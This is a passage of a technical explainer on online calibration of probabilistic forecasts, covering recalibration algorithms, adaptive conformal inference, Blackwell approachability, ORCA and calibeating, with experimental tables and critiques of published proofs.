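The argument for the second claim also starts from the subroutines. Each has low regret, so its squared loss is almost as low as if it had always output j/M, which is roughly what the baseline says in that bucket. To turn this into a statement about the CRPS, let $w_{tj}$ be the length of the range of outcomes for which the baseline's probability lies in bucket j in round t. Write $g_{tj}$ for the subroutine's output and $o_{tj}$ for the 0 or 1 it receives. When each bucket covers only a short range, the average extra loss is approximately

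$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{j=1}^{M}w_{tj}\left[(g_{tj}-o_{tj})^2-\left(\tfrac{j}{M}-o_{tj}\right)^2\right]$$

Low regret bounds the sum over rounds if the weights $w_{tj}$ are the same in every round. But a wide forecast has larger weights than a narrow one, so the weights change when the forecast's width does. The published argument does not account for this change because it fixes a value z and assumes that z belongs to the same bucket in every round.

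The gap matters, for example, when the baseline mixes narrow and wide forecasts. Suppose that in three quarters of the rounds, chosen at random, it spreads its probability evenly over an interval of length 1 and the outcome is at the top end. In the rest, the interval has length 20 and the outcome is in the middle. The subroutines learn that the outcome is in the middle a quarter of the time and at the top three quarters of the time, and the algorithm applies these frequencies to both kinds of forecast. The CRPS of the narrow forecasts improves from 0.33 to 0.03, but the CRPS of the wide ones worsens from 1.67 to 5.63. The average more than doubles, from 0.67 to 1.43, and finer buckets don't help.

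The argument does work in special cases, such as when every baseline forecast is uniform over an interval of the same length, the outcome always falls inside that interval, and the recalibrated forecast gives no probability to values outside it. But it gives no guarantee for a model whose uncertainty varies from case to case, and that variation is usually what makes probabilistic forecasts useful.

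Both claims would hold if the 2017 algorithm ran separately at each value on a fine grid of outcomes. At y = 0 in the example above, the odd rounds would then have their own subroutine, which would move towards 0 because it would receive only 0s. The squared loss at each grid value would stay close to the baseline's, and the sum of these losses approximates the CRPS. This approach would require more computation because the algorithm would need M subroutines for each grid value. With 1,000 values and 20 buckets, it would need 20,000 subroutines. Marx, Kuleshov and Ermon instead use Blackwell approachability to handle bounded numerical outcomes directly.

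### What marginal calibration offers a decision-maker

Suppose a grid operator uses a forecast of demand to estimate the cost of a plan. The cost is never negative and never falls as demand rises. Let $L_t$ be the expected cost according to the forecast. Demand at or above the actual outcome $y_t$ would cost at least as much as $y_t$ did, so

$$L_t\;\ge\;\ell(y_t)\times\Pr\nolimits_{F_t}(Y\ge y_t)$$

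If the actual cost is at least r times the forecast cost $L_t$, and $L_t$ is positive, then the forecast gave demand that high a probability of at most 1/r, so the outcome was in the top 1/r of the forecast distribution. With marginally calibrated forecasts, this happens in at most a fraction 1/r of rounds in the long run. For example, costs reach ten times their forecast at most 10% of the time. Deshpande and colleagues prove this as an extension of Markov's inequality to data that need not come from a probability distribution.

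The loss must either rise with the outcome in every round or fall with it in every round, a condition that the theorem doesn't state clearly. In the odd-even example, let the loss be 1 in odd rounds if the outcome is above 0, 1 in even rounds if it is below 10, and 0 otherwise. The recalibrated forecasts give an expected loss of 0.5, but the actual loss is 1 in every round. The bound would allow the loss to reach twice its forecast in at most half the rounds.

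Even with a consistent direction, the result doesn't guarantee that the average forecast matches the average outcome. *Calibrated Uncertainty Estimation Improves Bayesian Optimization* (Deshpande and Kuleshov, 2021) incorrectly states that quantile-calibrated forecasts of a non-negative number have the correct mean on i.i.d. data. Suppose half of the forecasts are uniform from 0 to 1, with outcomes spread evenly over the lower half of that range. The other forecasts are uniform from 0 to 100, with outcomes spread evenly over the upper half. Every quantile is correct overall, but the average forecast is 25.25 and the average outcome is about 37.6. If these numbers were costs, an operator who budgeted for the average forecast would run short.

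### Tests on streams of data

Deshpande and colleagues fed four UCI datasets to the algorithm in small batches and refitted the baseline, a Bayesian linear model, at each batch. They compared the algorithm with a density-estimation method for i.i.d. data and with a non-randomised version that outputs the average of each subroutine's distribution. They measured error by dividing the forecast distribution into ranges and adding up the squared gaps between the predicted and observed shares of outcomes in each.

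| Dataset | Baseline | Density estimation | Non-randomised | Randomised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity to *Daphnia magna* | 0.0081 | 0.0055 | 0.0058 | 0.0027 |
| Toxicity to fathead minnow | 0.0111 | 0.0097 | 0.0084 | 0.0031 |
| Energy efficiency of buildings | 0.3322 | 0.2857 | 0.1702 | 0.1156 |
| Facebook comment volume | 0.2510 | 0.0589 | 0.0623 | 0.0518 |

The randomised algorithm had the lowest error on all four. Its error of 0.116 on the energy data is still large. An error of that size would arise, for example, if a range meant to hold 20% of outcomes held 48%, and two others held 6% each instead of 20%. The score measures only marginal calibration, and the paper reports no CRPS figures, so the experiments don't test the claims about fixed values or accuracy.

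The authors also tried the algorithm in Bayesian optimisation, a method for finding the minimum of a function when each evaluation takes substantial resources. A statistical model, here a Gaussian process, forecasts the function's value at untested points, and the optimiser uses the forecasts to choose where to evaluate next. The data are not i.i.d., because each choice depends on earlier results. If the model is overconfident, the optimiser can rule out regions it has never tested and stop searching too early. The table gives the lowest value found on four standard test functions, averaged over five runs, with standard errors in brackets.

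| Function | Original forecasts | Recalibrated forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Ackley, 2 dimensions | 9.925 (3.502) | 8.313 (3.403) |
| Six-hump camel, 2 dimensions | −0.378 (0.146) | −1.029 (0.002) |
| Ackley, 10 dimensions | 14.638 (0.591) | 10.867 (2.343) |
| Alpine, 10 dimensions | 13.911 (1.846) | 12.163 (1.555) |

All four averages improved, but only the improvement on the six-hump camel function is clear. The recalibrated search came very close to that function's true minimum of about −1.032. On the two-dimensional Ackley function, the difference is less than half of either standard error.

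*Online Calibrated and Conformal Prediction Improves Bayesian Optimization* (Deshpande, Marx and Kuleshov, 2024) reports better optima in fewer steps on test functions and in tuning machine-learning models. An earlier version, by Deshpande and Kuleshov, used the 2018 method. In its test on the one-dimensional Forrester function, all three starting points missed the region with the global minimum. The original model's intervals were so narrow that the search never tried that region and got stuck at a local minimum. Recalibration widened the intervals, and the search went to that region at once. But recalibration did better in only one run in five on the Cross-in-Tray function, which has sharp edges, and it didn't help tune an image classifier on the SVHN dataset of house numbers.

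### Tracking a single interval

If a user needs only one interval, a much simpler method achieves marginal calibration. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, start from a model's point forecast and add a margin on each side, taken from the sizes of recent errors. To miss 10% of outcomes, the margin would normally be the 90% quantile of those errors. Their method instead uses the $1-\alpha_t$ quantile and adjusts $\alpha_t$ after every round:

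$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma(\alpha-\text{err}_t)$$

Here α is the target miss rate, γ is a step size, and $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the interval missed the outcome and 0 otherwise. A miss makes the next interval wider, and a hit makes it slightly narrower.

The proof takes a few lines. If $\alpha_t$ drops below 0, the method outputs the whole number line, which can't miss, so $\alpha_t$ rises again. If it exceeds 1, the method outputs the empty set, which must miss, so $\alpha_t$ falls. It therefore always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. But its total change over T rounds is γ times the difference between the target number of misses and the actual number, so that difference can't keep growing:

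$$\left|\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{err}_t-\alpha\right|\le\frac{\max(\alpha_1,1-\alpha_1)+\gamma}{T\gamma}$$

With their step size of 0.005 and a target of 10%, the miss rate is within 1.8 percentage points of the target after 10,000 rounds. The bound holds on every sequence, even if the adversary sees the interval before choosing the outcome, and the method needs no randomisation. The impossibility result for deterministic forecasters concerns conditional calibration, so it doesn't contradict this bound. In a test on stock volatility, the method kept coverage close to 90% for Fannie Mae through the 2008 financial crisis, when a version with fixed $\alpha_t$ failed.

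Intervals with correct coverage may not be useful. A forecaster could cover exactly 90% of outcomes without looking at the data by outputting the whole number line in nine rounds out of ten and the empty set in the tenth. Deshpande and colleagues therefore present their regret claim as the main advantage over adaptive conformal inference, which tracks one interval and does not guarantee accuracy relative to a baseline. Since that claim fails when forecast widths vary, the advantage is smaller than they suggest.

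Ramalingam, Kiyani and Roth (2025), in *The Relationship Between No-Regret Learning and Online Conformal Prediction*, show that ordinary low regret implies correct coverage on i.i.d. data but not against an adversary. Low swap regret, a stronger condition, is closely tied to coverage that is correct separately for each threshold the method uses. This parallels the link between internal regret and calibration for yes-or-no forecasts.

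In *Adaptive Conformal Inference through the Lens of Blackwell Approachability*, Principato and Stoltz (2026) object that this kind of regret is hard to interpret in terms of interval length. They treat coverage and length as two payoffs in a repeated game. Their strategy guarantees coverage on every sequence and produces shorter intervals when the data are more predictable. They cite a 2026 impossibility result by Srinivas, which rules out any non-trivial guarantee on length against an unrestricted adversary.

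## Faster and more general methods from repeated games

The 2017 algorithm runs a separate calibration subroutine for each bucket of baseline forecasts, so each subroutine learns only from its own rounds. Newer methods treat the task as one repeated game. In each round the forecaster receives a vector of errors, with several entries for calibration and one for the loss relative to the baseline, and tries to bring the average of each entry close to its target. In 1956 the statistician David Blackwell proved the approachability theorem, which establishes when a player can do this whatever the opponent does.

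### How approachability works

Suppose the forecaster uses multiples of 10%, so calibration takes up eleven entries. When the forecast is 40%, the entry for 40% is $0.4-y_t$ and the others are zero. A rainy day lowers the running total for 40% by 0.6 and a dry day raises it by 0.4, so the total stays near zero only if it rains on about 40% of those days. The calibration error is the sum of the absolute values of the eleven averages.

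Write $\pi_t$ for the vector in round t and $S_t$ for the sum of all vectors so far. Then

$$\|S_t\|^2=\|S_{t-1}\|^2+2\langle S_{t-1},\pi_t\rangle+\|\pi_t\|^2$$

The last term is at most some constant B, which is 1 here. The middle term is negative when the new errors offset the old ones. If the forecaster can always keep it at or below zero, whatever the outcome, the squared length of the sum grows by at most B per round. After T rounds it is at most BT, and the average vector satisfies

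$$\left\|\frac{S_T}{T}\right\|^2\le\frac{B}{T}$$

For example, suppose it has rained on two more days than expected after forecasts of 40%, and on one day fewer than expected after forecasts of 50%. The totals are −2 and +1. Let the forecaster draw 40% with probability 1/3 and 50% with probability 2/3. If it rains, the expected inner product of the old totals and the new errors is

$$\tfrac13(-2)(-0.6)+\tfrac23(1)(-0.5)\approx0.067$$

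If it stays dry, the result is also 0.067, so the adversary gains nothing by choosing one outcome over the other. This 0.067 comes from the gap between the two forecasts and shrinks on a finer grid. Gupta and Ramdas prove that for calibration to within a fixed tolerance, the resulting rate of $1/\sqrt T$ is the best possible in general.

### One recipe for many kinds of calibration

Marx and Kuleshov extend this idea to any finite set of classes and to numbers in a bounded range. Their general payoff for a forecast distribution p, features x and outcome y is

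$$\pi(x,p,y)=c(x,p)\otimes\bigl(\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim p}[w(y')]-w(y)\bigr)$$

The function w specifies which quantities should match between forecasts and outcomes on average, and c specifies the rounds on which they should match. The symbol ⊗ pairs every entry of c with every entry of the difference.

| Kind of calibration | Quantity that should match (w) | Rounds that count (c) |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no | Whether the event happens | Rounds with similar forecasts |
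| Moment matching | The outcome and its square | All rounds |
| Decision calibration | The utility of each action | Rounds on which the forecast favours a given action |

Decision calibration protects a user who always takes the action with the highest expected utility under the forecast. On the rounds when that action is A, the forecast gives A at least as much expected utility as action B. If the forecast utilities of A and B match their actual utilities on average over those rounds, A did at least as well as B, so the user couldn't have gained by taking B on all of them instead.

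Marx and Kuleshov's theorem requires the payoff to be bounded, to have an expected value of zero when the outcome is drawn from the forecast distribution, and to change continuously with the forecast. Every round then has a forecast that keeps the inner product at or below zero, so the squared miscalibration is at most B/T. If the adversary had to announce the distribution of the next outcome, the forecaster could report it, and the expected payoff would be zero. The Ky Fan inequality, a relative of the minimax theorem, shows that the forecaster can do as well when it moves first. Hart's short minimax proof of calibration reversed the order of moves for the whole game at once, which made the strategy impossibly large, whereas here the forecaster solves one problem per round.

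The continuity condition makes randomising unnecessary. Ordinary calibration puts forecasts of 49.9% and 50.1% in separate groups. Smoothed calibration lets a forecast count partly towards neighbouring groups, so the accumulated error near a forecast p is a continuous function g(p), which is positive where past forecasts were too high. The inner product is then $g(p)(p-y)$. If g(0) is zero or positive, a forecast of 0 keeps the product at or below zero, and if g(1) is zero or negative, a forecast of 1 does. Otherwise g(0) is negative and g(1) is positive, so g(p) equals zero for some p between 0 and 1. The forecaster announces that p, which makes the product zero whatever the outcome.

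A forecaster can pass a smoothed test even if the adversary sees the forecast first, but passing gives a weaker assurance. Suppose the adversary makes it rain when the forecast is below 50% and keeps it dry when the forecast is above 50%. A forecaster who alternates between 49.9% and 50.1% would then be wrong about both groups of days, since it would rain after every 49.9% forecast and never after a 50.1% forecast. The forecasts would still pass a smoothed test, because it would rain on half of the days with a forecast near 50%.

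A related measure, distance to calibration, is how far the forecasts would have to move on average to become perfectly calibrated. In this example it is only 0.001. *An Elementary Predictor Obtaining 2√T Distance to Calibration*, by Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, gives a simple deterministic algorithm that keeps the average distance below $2/\sqrt T$, or 0.1 after 400 rounds.

### Recalibration with ORCA

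A forecaster that makes roughly correct assumptions about the weather usually predicts better than one designed for any sequence of outcomes. Since most real data are not adversarial, Marx and Kuleshov use their method to recalibrate existing forecasters. They add an entry for the new forecast's loss minus the baseline's, or one entry per baseline if there are several. Only a positive average should count as an error, since the new forecaster is allowed to beat its baseline. The argument from an announced distribution still works for a proper loss, because reporting the true distribution has an expected loss no higher than the baseline's.

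Finding the right forecast in each round can be computationally hard. Marx and Kuleshov give exact solvers for several kinds of calibration, but the solvers don't combine easily. For the general case they propose ORCA (Online Regression Calibration against an Adversary). It describes the forecast with tens or hundreds of parameters, calculates the worst outcome for that forecast, and adjusts the parameters by gradient descent to make the worst case less harmful.

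If the worst-case inner product falls to zero or below, the step meets the requirement of the theorem. If the search gets stuck above zero, ORCA issues the best forecast it has found, and the B/T bound no longer applies. The user can at least see this before the outcome arrives. (The check is itself approximate, because ORCA searches a simplified set of outcomes.)

The authors recalibrated four online models on hourly wind generation in Texas and monthly sunspot counts, with 1,000 forecasts for each dataset. They compared ORCA with the 2018 isotonic method, which they refitted at every step. The calibration error in the table is the sum of squared gaps at 99 quantiles. The accuracy measure, SMAPE, is the average absolute error of the forecast's mean as a fraction of the typical size of forecast and outcome. Lower values are better for both measures.

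| Data and baseline | Calibration error: baseline / isotonic / ORCA | SMAPE: baseline / isotonic / ORCA |
|---|---|---|
| Wind, gradient trees | 0.163 / 0.246 / 0.013 | 0.403 / 0.554 / 0.405 |
| Wind, neural network | 0.142 / 0.121 / 0.083 | 0.353 / 0.567 / 0.397 |
| Wind, Hoeffding tree | 0.212 / 0.186 / 0.016 | 0.545 / 0.428 / 0.431 |
| Wind, past distribution | 0.126 / 0.094 / 0.017 | 0.545 / 0.359 / 0.391 |
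| Sunspots, gradient trees | 0.100 / 0.242 / 0.045 | 0.505 / 1.081 / 0.513 |
| Sunspots, neural network | 0.048 / 0.147 / 0.042 | 0.447 / 1.061 / 0.453 |
| Sunspots, Hoeffding tree | 0.072 / 0.116 / 0.040 | 0.432 / 1.061 / 0.479 |
| Sunspots, past distribution | 0.046 / 0.084 / 0.040 | 0.534 / 1.016 / 0.576 |

ORCA lowered the calibration error in all eight settings, by 13% to 92%. For the Hoeffding tree on wind data, the typical gap at a quantile fell from about 4.6 percentage points to 1.3. Isotonic recalibration raised the calibration error in five settings, including all four with sunspots, where it also roughly doubled the SMAPE.

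The paper states that ORCA worsened SMAPE by less than 10% in seven of the eight cases, but its table shows six. The exceptions are the neural network on wind (12.5%) and the Hoeffding tree on sunspots (10.9%). SMAPE is also a poor test of the accuracy guarantee, because ORCA was set to match the baseline on CRPS and mean squared error, and the table gives neither.

In a second experiment, an adversary picked each outcome between 0 and 1 to maximise the quantile error, and ORCA kept that error lower than the other methods. A third experiment simulated a wind farm that commits each day to an output for each of the next 24 hours. The penalty is 1 + λ for each unit generated above the commitment and 1 − λ for each unit below it. The best commitment is the (1 + λ)/2 quantile of the forecast, so errors in the quantiles cost money. Recalibrating the forecasts with ORCA consistently lowered the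 penalty.

### How many rounds recalibration needs

For yes-or-no outcomes, researchers have worked out how quickly a forecaster can achieve both calibration and low excess loss. A common target is a calibration error of ε and an excess loss of ε². These tolerances match because a forecast that is off by ε raises the expected squared loss by ε².

Okoroafor and colleagues replace the 2017 algorithm's many subroutines with a single game. On a grid of spacing 1/m, their error vector has m + 1 entries for calibration and one for excess loss, whereas the 2017 method in effect uses about m² entries. In each round, the algorithm uses binary search to find either one grid value to announce or two neighbouring values to choose between at random. A low-regret learner sets the weight on each kind of error. This approach relies on *Blackwell Approachability and Low-Regret Learning are Equivalent* (Abernethy,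 Bartlett and Hazan, 2010), which shows how to efficiently convert any algorithm for one of these problems into an algorithm for the other.

The single learner has an error of about $1/\sqrt{\epsilon T}$ in both goals. This is small enough for calibration after $\epsilon^{-3}$ rounds, but reaching an excess loss of $\epsilon^2$ takes $\epsilon^{-5}$ rounds. Hu and colleagues say the method needs $\epsilon^{-4}$ rounds, but the theorem in both the preprint and the published version gives $\epsilon^{-5}$.

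Hu and colleagues reach $\epsilon^{-3}$ by treating calibration and excess loss differently. One learner tracks which forecasts have been too high or too low, and another shifts weight between the two goals. The second learner starts with all its weight on excess loss, so the error from learning the right balance affects only calibration, which has the looser tolerance. The table sets ε = 0.1 and ignores constants.

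| Method | Rounds | ε = 0.1 | At one forecast an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 algorithm | $\epsilon^{-8}$ | 100,000,000 | 11,400 years |
| Okoroafor and colleagues | $\epsilon^{-5}$ | 100,000 | 11 years |
| Hu and colleagues | $\epsilon^{-3}$ | 1,000 | 6 weeks |

The constants in Hu and colleagues' proof matter in practice. They give a bound of about 230,000 rounds for the squared loss at ε = 0.1, though the method may do well much sooner.

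They also prove that no method can improve on $\epsilon^{-3}$ by more than a constant factor. In their hard case, the baseline cycles through forecasts between 1/4 and 3/4, spaced ε apart, and each event happens with exactly the forecast probability. Moving a forecast by d raises the expected squared loss by d², so an excess loss of ε² allows typical moves of only about ε. The forecaster therefore can't merge many baseline values into one, so each value it uses gets only about εT rounds. Over that many rounds, chance alone makes the observed frequency miss the true probability by about $1/\sqrt{\epsilon T}$. The forecaster can shift its forecasts to cancel some of this error, but only about ε of it. Reducing the calibration error to ε therefore takes about $\epsilon^{-3}$ rounds. Language models suggested this argument from a related lower bound that the researchers gave them.

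Calibration is easier when the forecaster doesn't also have to stay within $\epsilon^2$ of a baseline's loss. For calibration alone, Foster and Vohra's rate of $\epsilon^{-3}$ was the best known for almost thirty years. In 2025, *Breaking the T^(2/3) Barrier for Sequential Calibration*, by Dagan, Daskalakis and colleagues, gave a method that needs slightly fewer rounds. The lower bound for recalibration rules out the same improvement when the loss requirement is added.

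### Calibeating

Recalibration requires only that the forecaster's loss not rise much above the baseline's. Foster and Hart's calibeating requires the forecaster to improve on the baseline, with a loss close to the baseline's refinement score, which is the baseline's loss minus its calibration error.

Correcting the forecasts in hindsight would reach this score, but an online method can use only averages of past outcomes. If the baseline forecast is 70% today, and it rained on 40% of the earlier days with that forecast, the new forecast is 40%. The earlier baseline gives 0.62 before every 0 and 0.68 before every 1. Calibeating keeps a separate average for each of these two forecasts, so its loss falls towards zero.

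*Calibeating Made Simple* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows that calibeating is equivalent to minimising regret. The refinement score is the loss of the best constant forecast for each group of days with the same baseline forecast, so a learner with low regret in every group comes close to it. For the squared loss, the total shortfall grows only with the logarithm of T. The baseline must repeat its values. If it gives a new number every day, the learner has no earlier days in the same group to average, and it cannot match the benchmark, which is then a perfect score.

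Calibeating doesn't guarantee calibration, because an adversary can predict the past averages and choose outcomes that contradict them. Hu and colleagues solve this by using the calibeating forecasts as a new baseline for their recalibration algorithm. The resulting forecasts are calibrated to within ε, and their loss is within about ε² of the original baseline's refinement score. If that baseline uses about 1/ε different values, this takes $\epsilon^{-3}$ rounds, up to logarithmic factors, which answers a question that Chen and colleagues had left open.

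They tested the methods on a neural network that distinguishes cats from dogs with 89.6% accuracy. They replayed 2,000 test images in random order for 200,000 steps. From the halfway point, they flipped each label with probability 20%. The network's predictions stayed the same, and its calibration error over the whole run was 0.154. Calibeating lowered this to 0.058, recalibration to 0.012, and the two together to 0.013.

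Recalibration alone seems to have reduced accuracy somewhat. The network's test accuracy and the flip rate imply that it was right about 81.7% of the time over the whole run, compared with 78.6% after recalibration. The guarantee doesn't rule out such a drop, because it covers losses that change gradually with the forecast, and classification accuracy changes abruptly when the forecast crosses 50%. Using both methods together gave 82.4% accuracy and the best squared loss.

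Forecasts can have a low calibration error over the whole run and still be wrong after the shift. For images that were dogs 99% of the time before the flips, the "dog" label applies only about 79% of the time afterwards. A constant forecast of 89% would look calibrated over the full run but be off by about 10 percentage points in each half.

Gupta and Ramdas offer a simpler way to follow such changes. Their online Platt scaling multiplies the baseline's log odds by a number a, adds a number b, and converts the result back to a probability. Online logistic regression updates a and b after each outcome. In the earlier medical example, halving the odds of illness lowered the correct probability from 45% to 29%. Halving the odds subtracts 0.69 from every patient's log odds, so the method can correct all the forecasts by learning one new value of b. Two parameters can't fit every distortion, so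 they apply calibeating to the output to correct the remaining errors.
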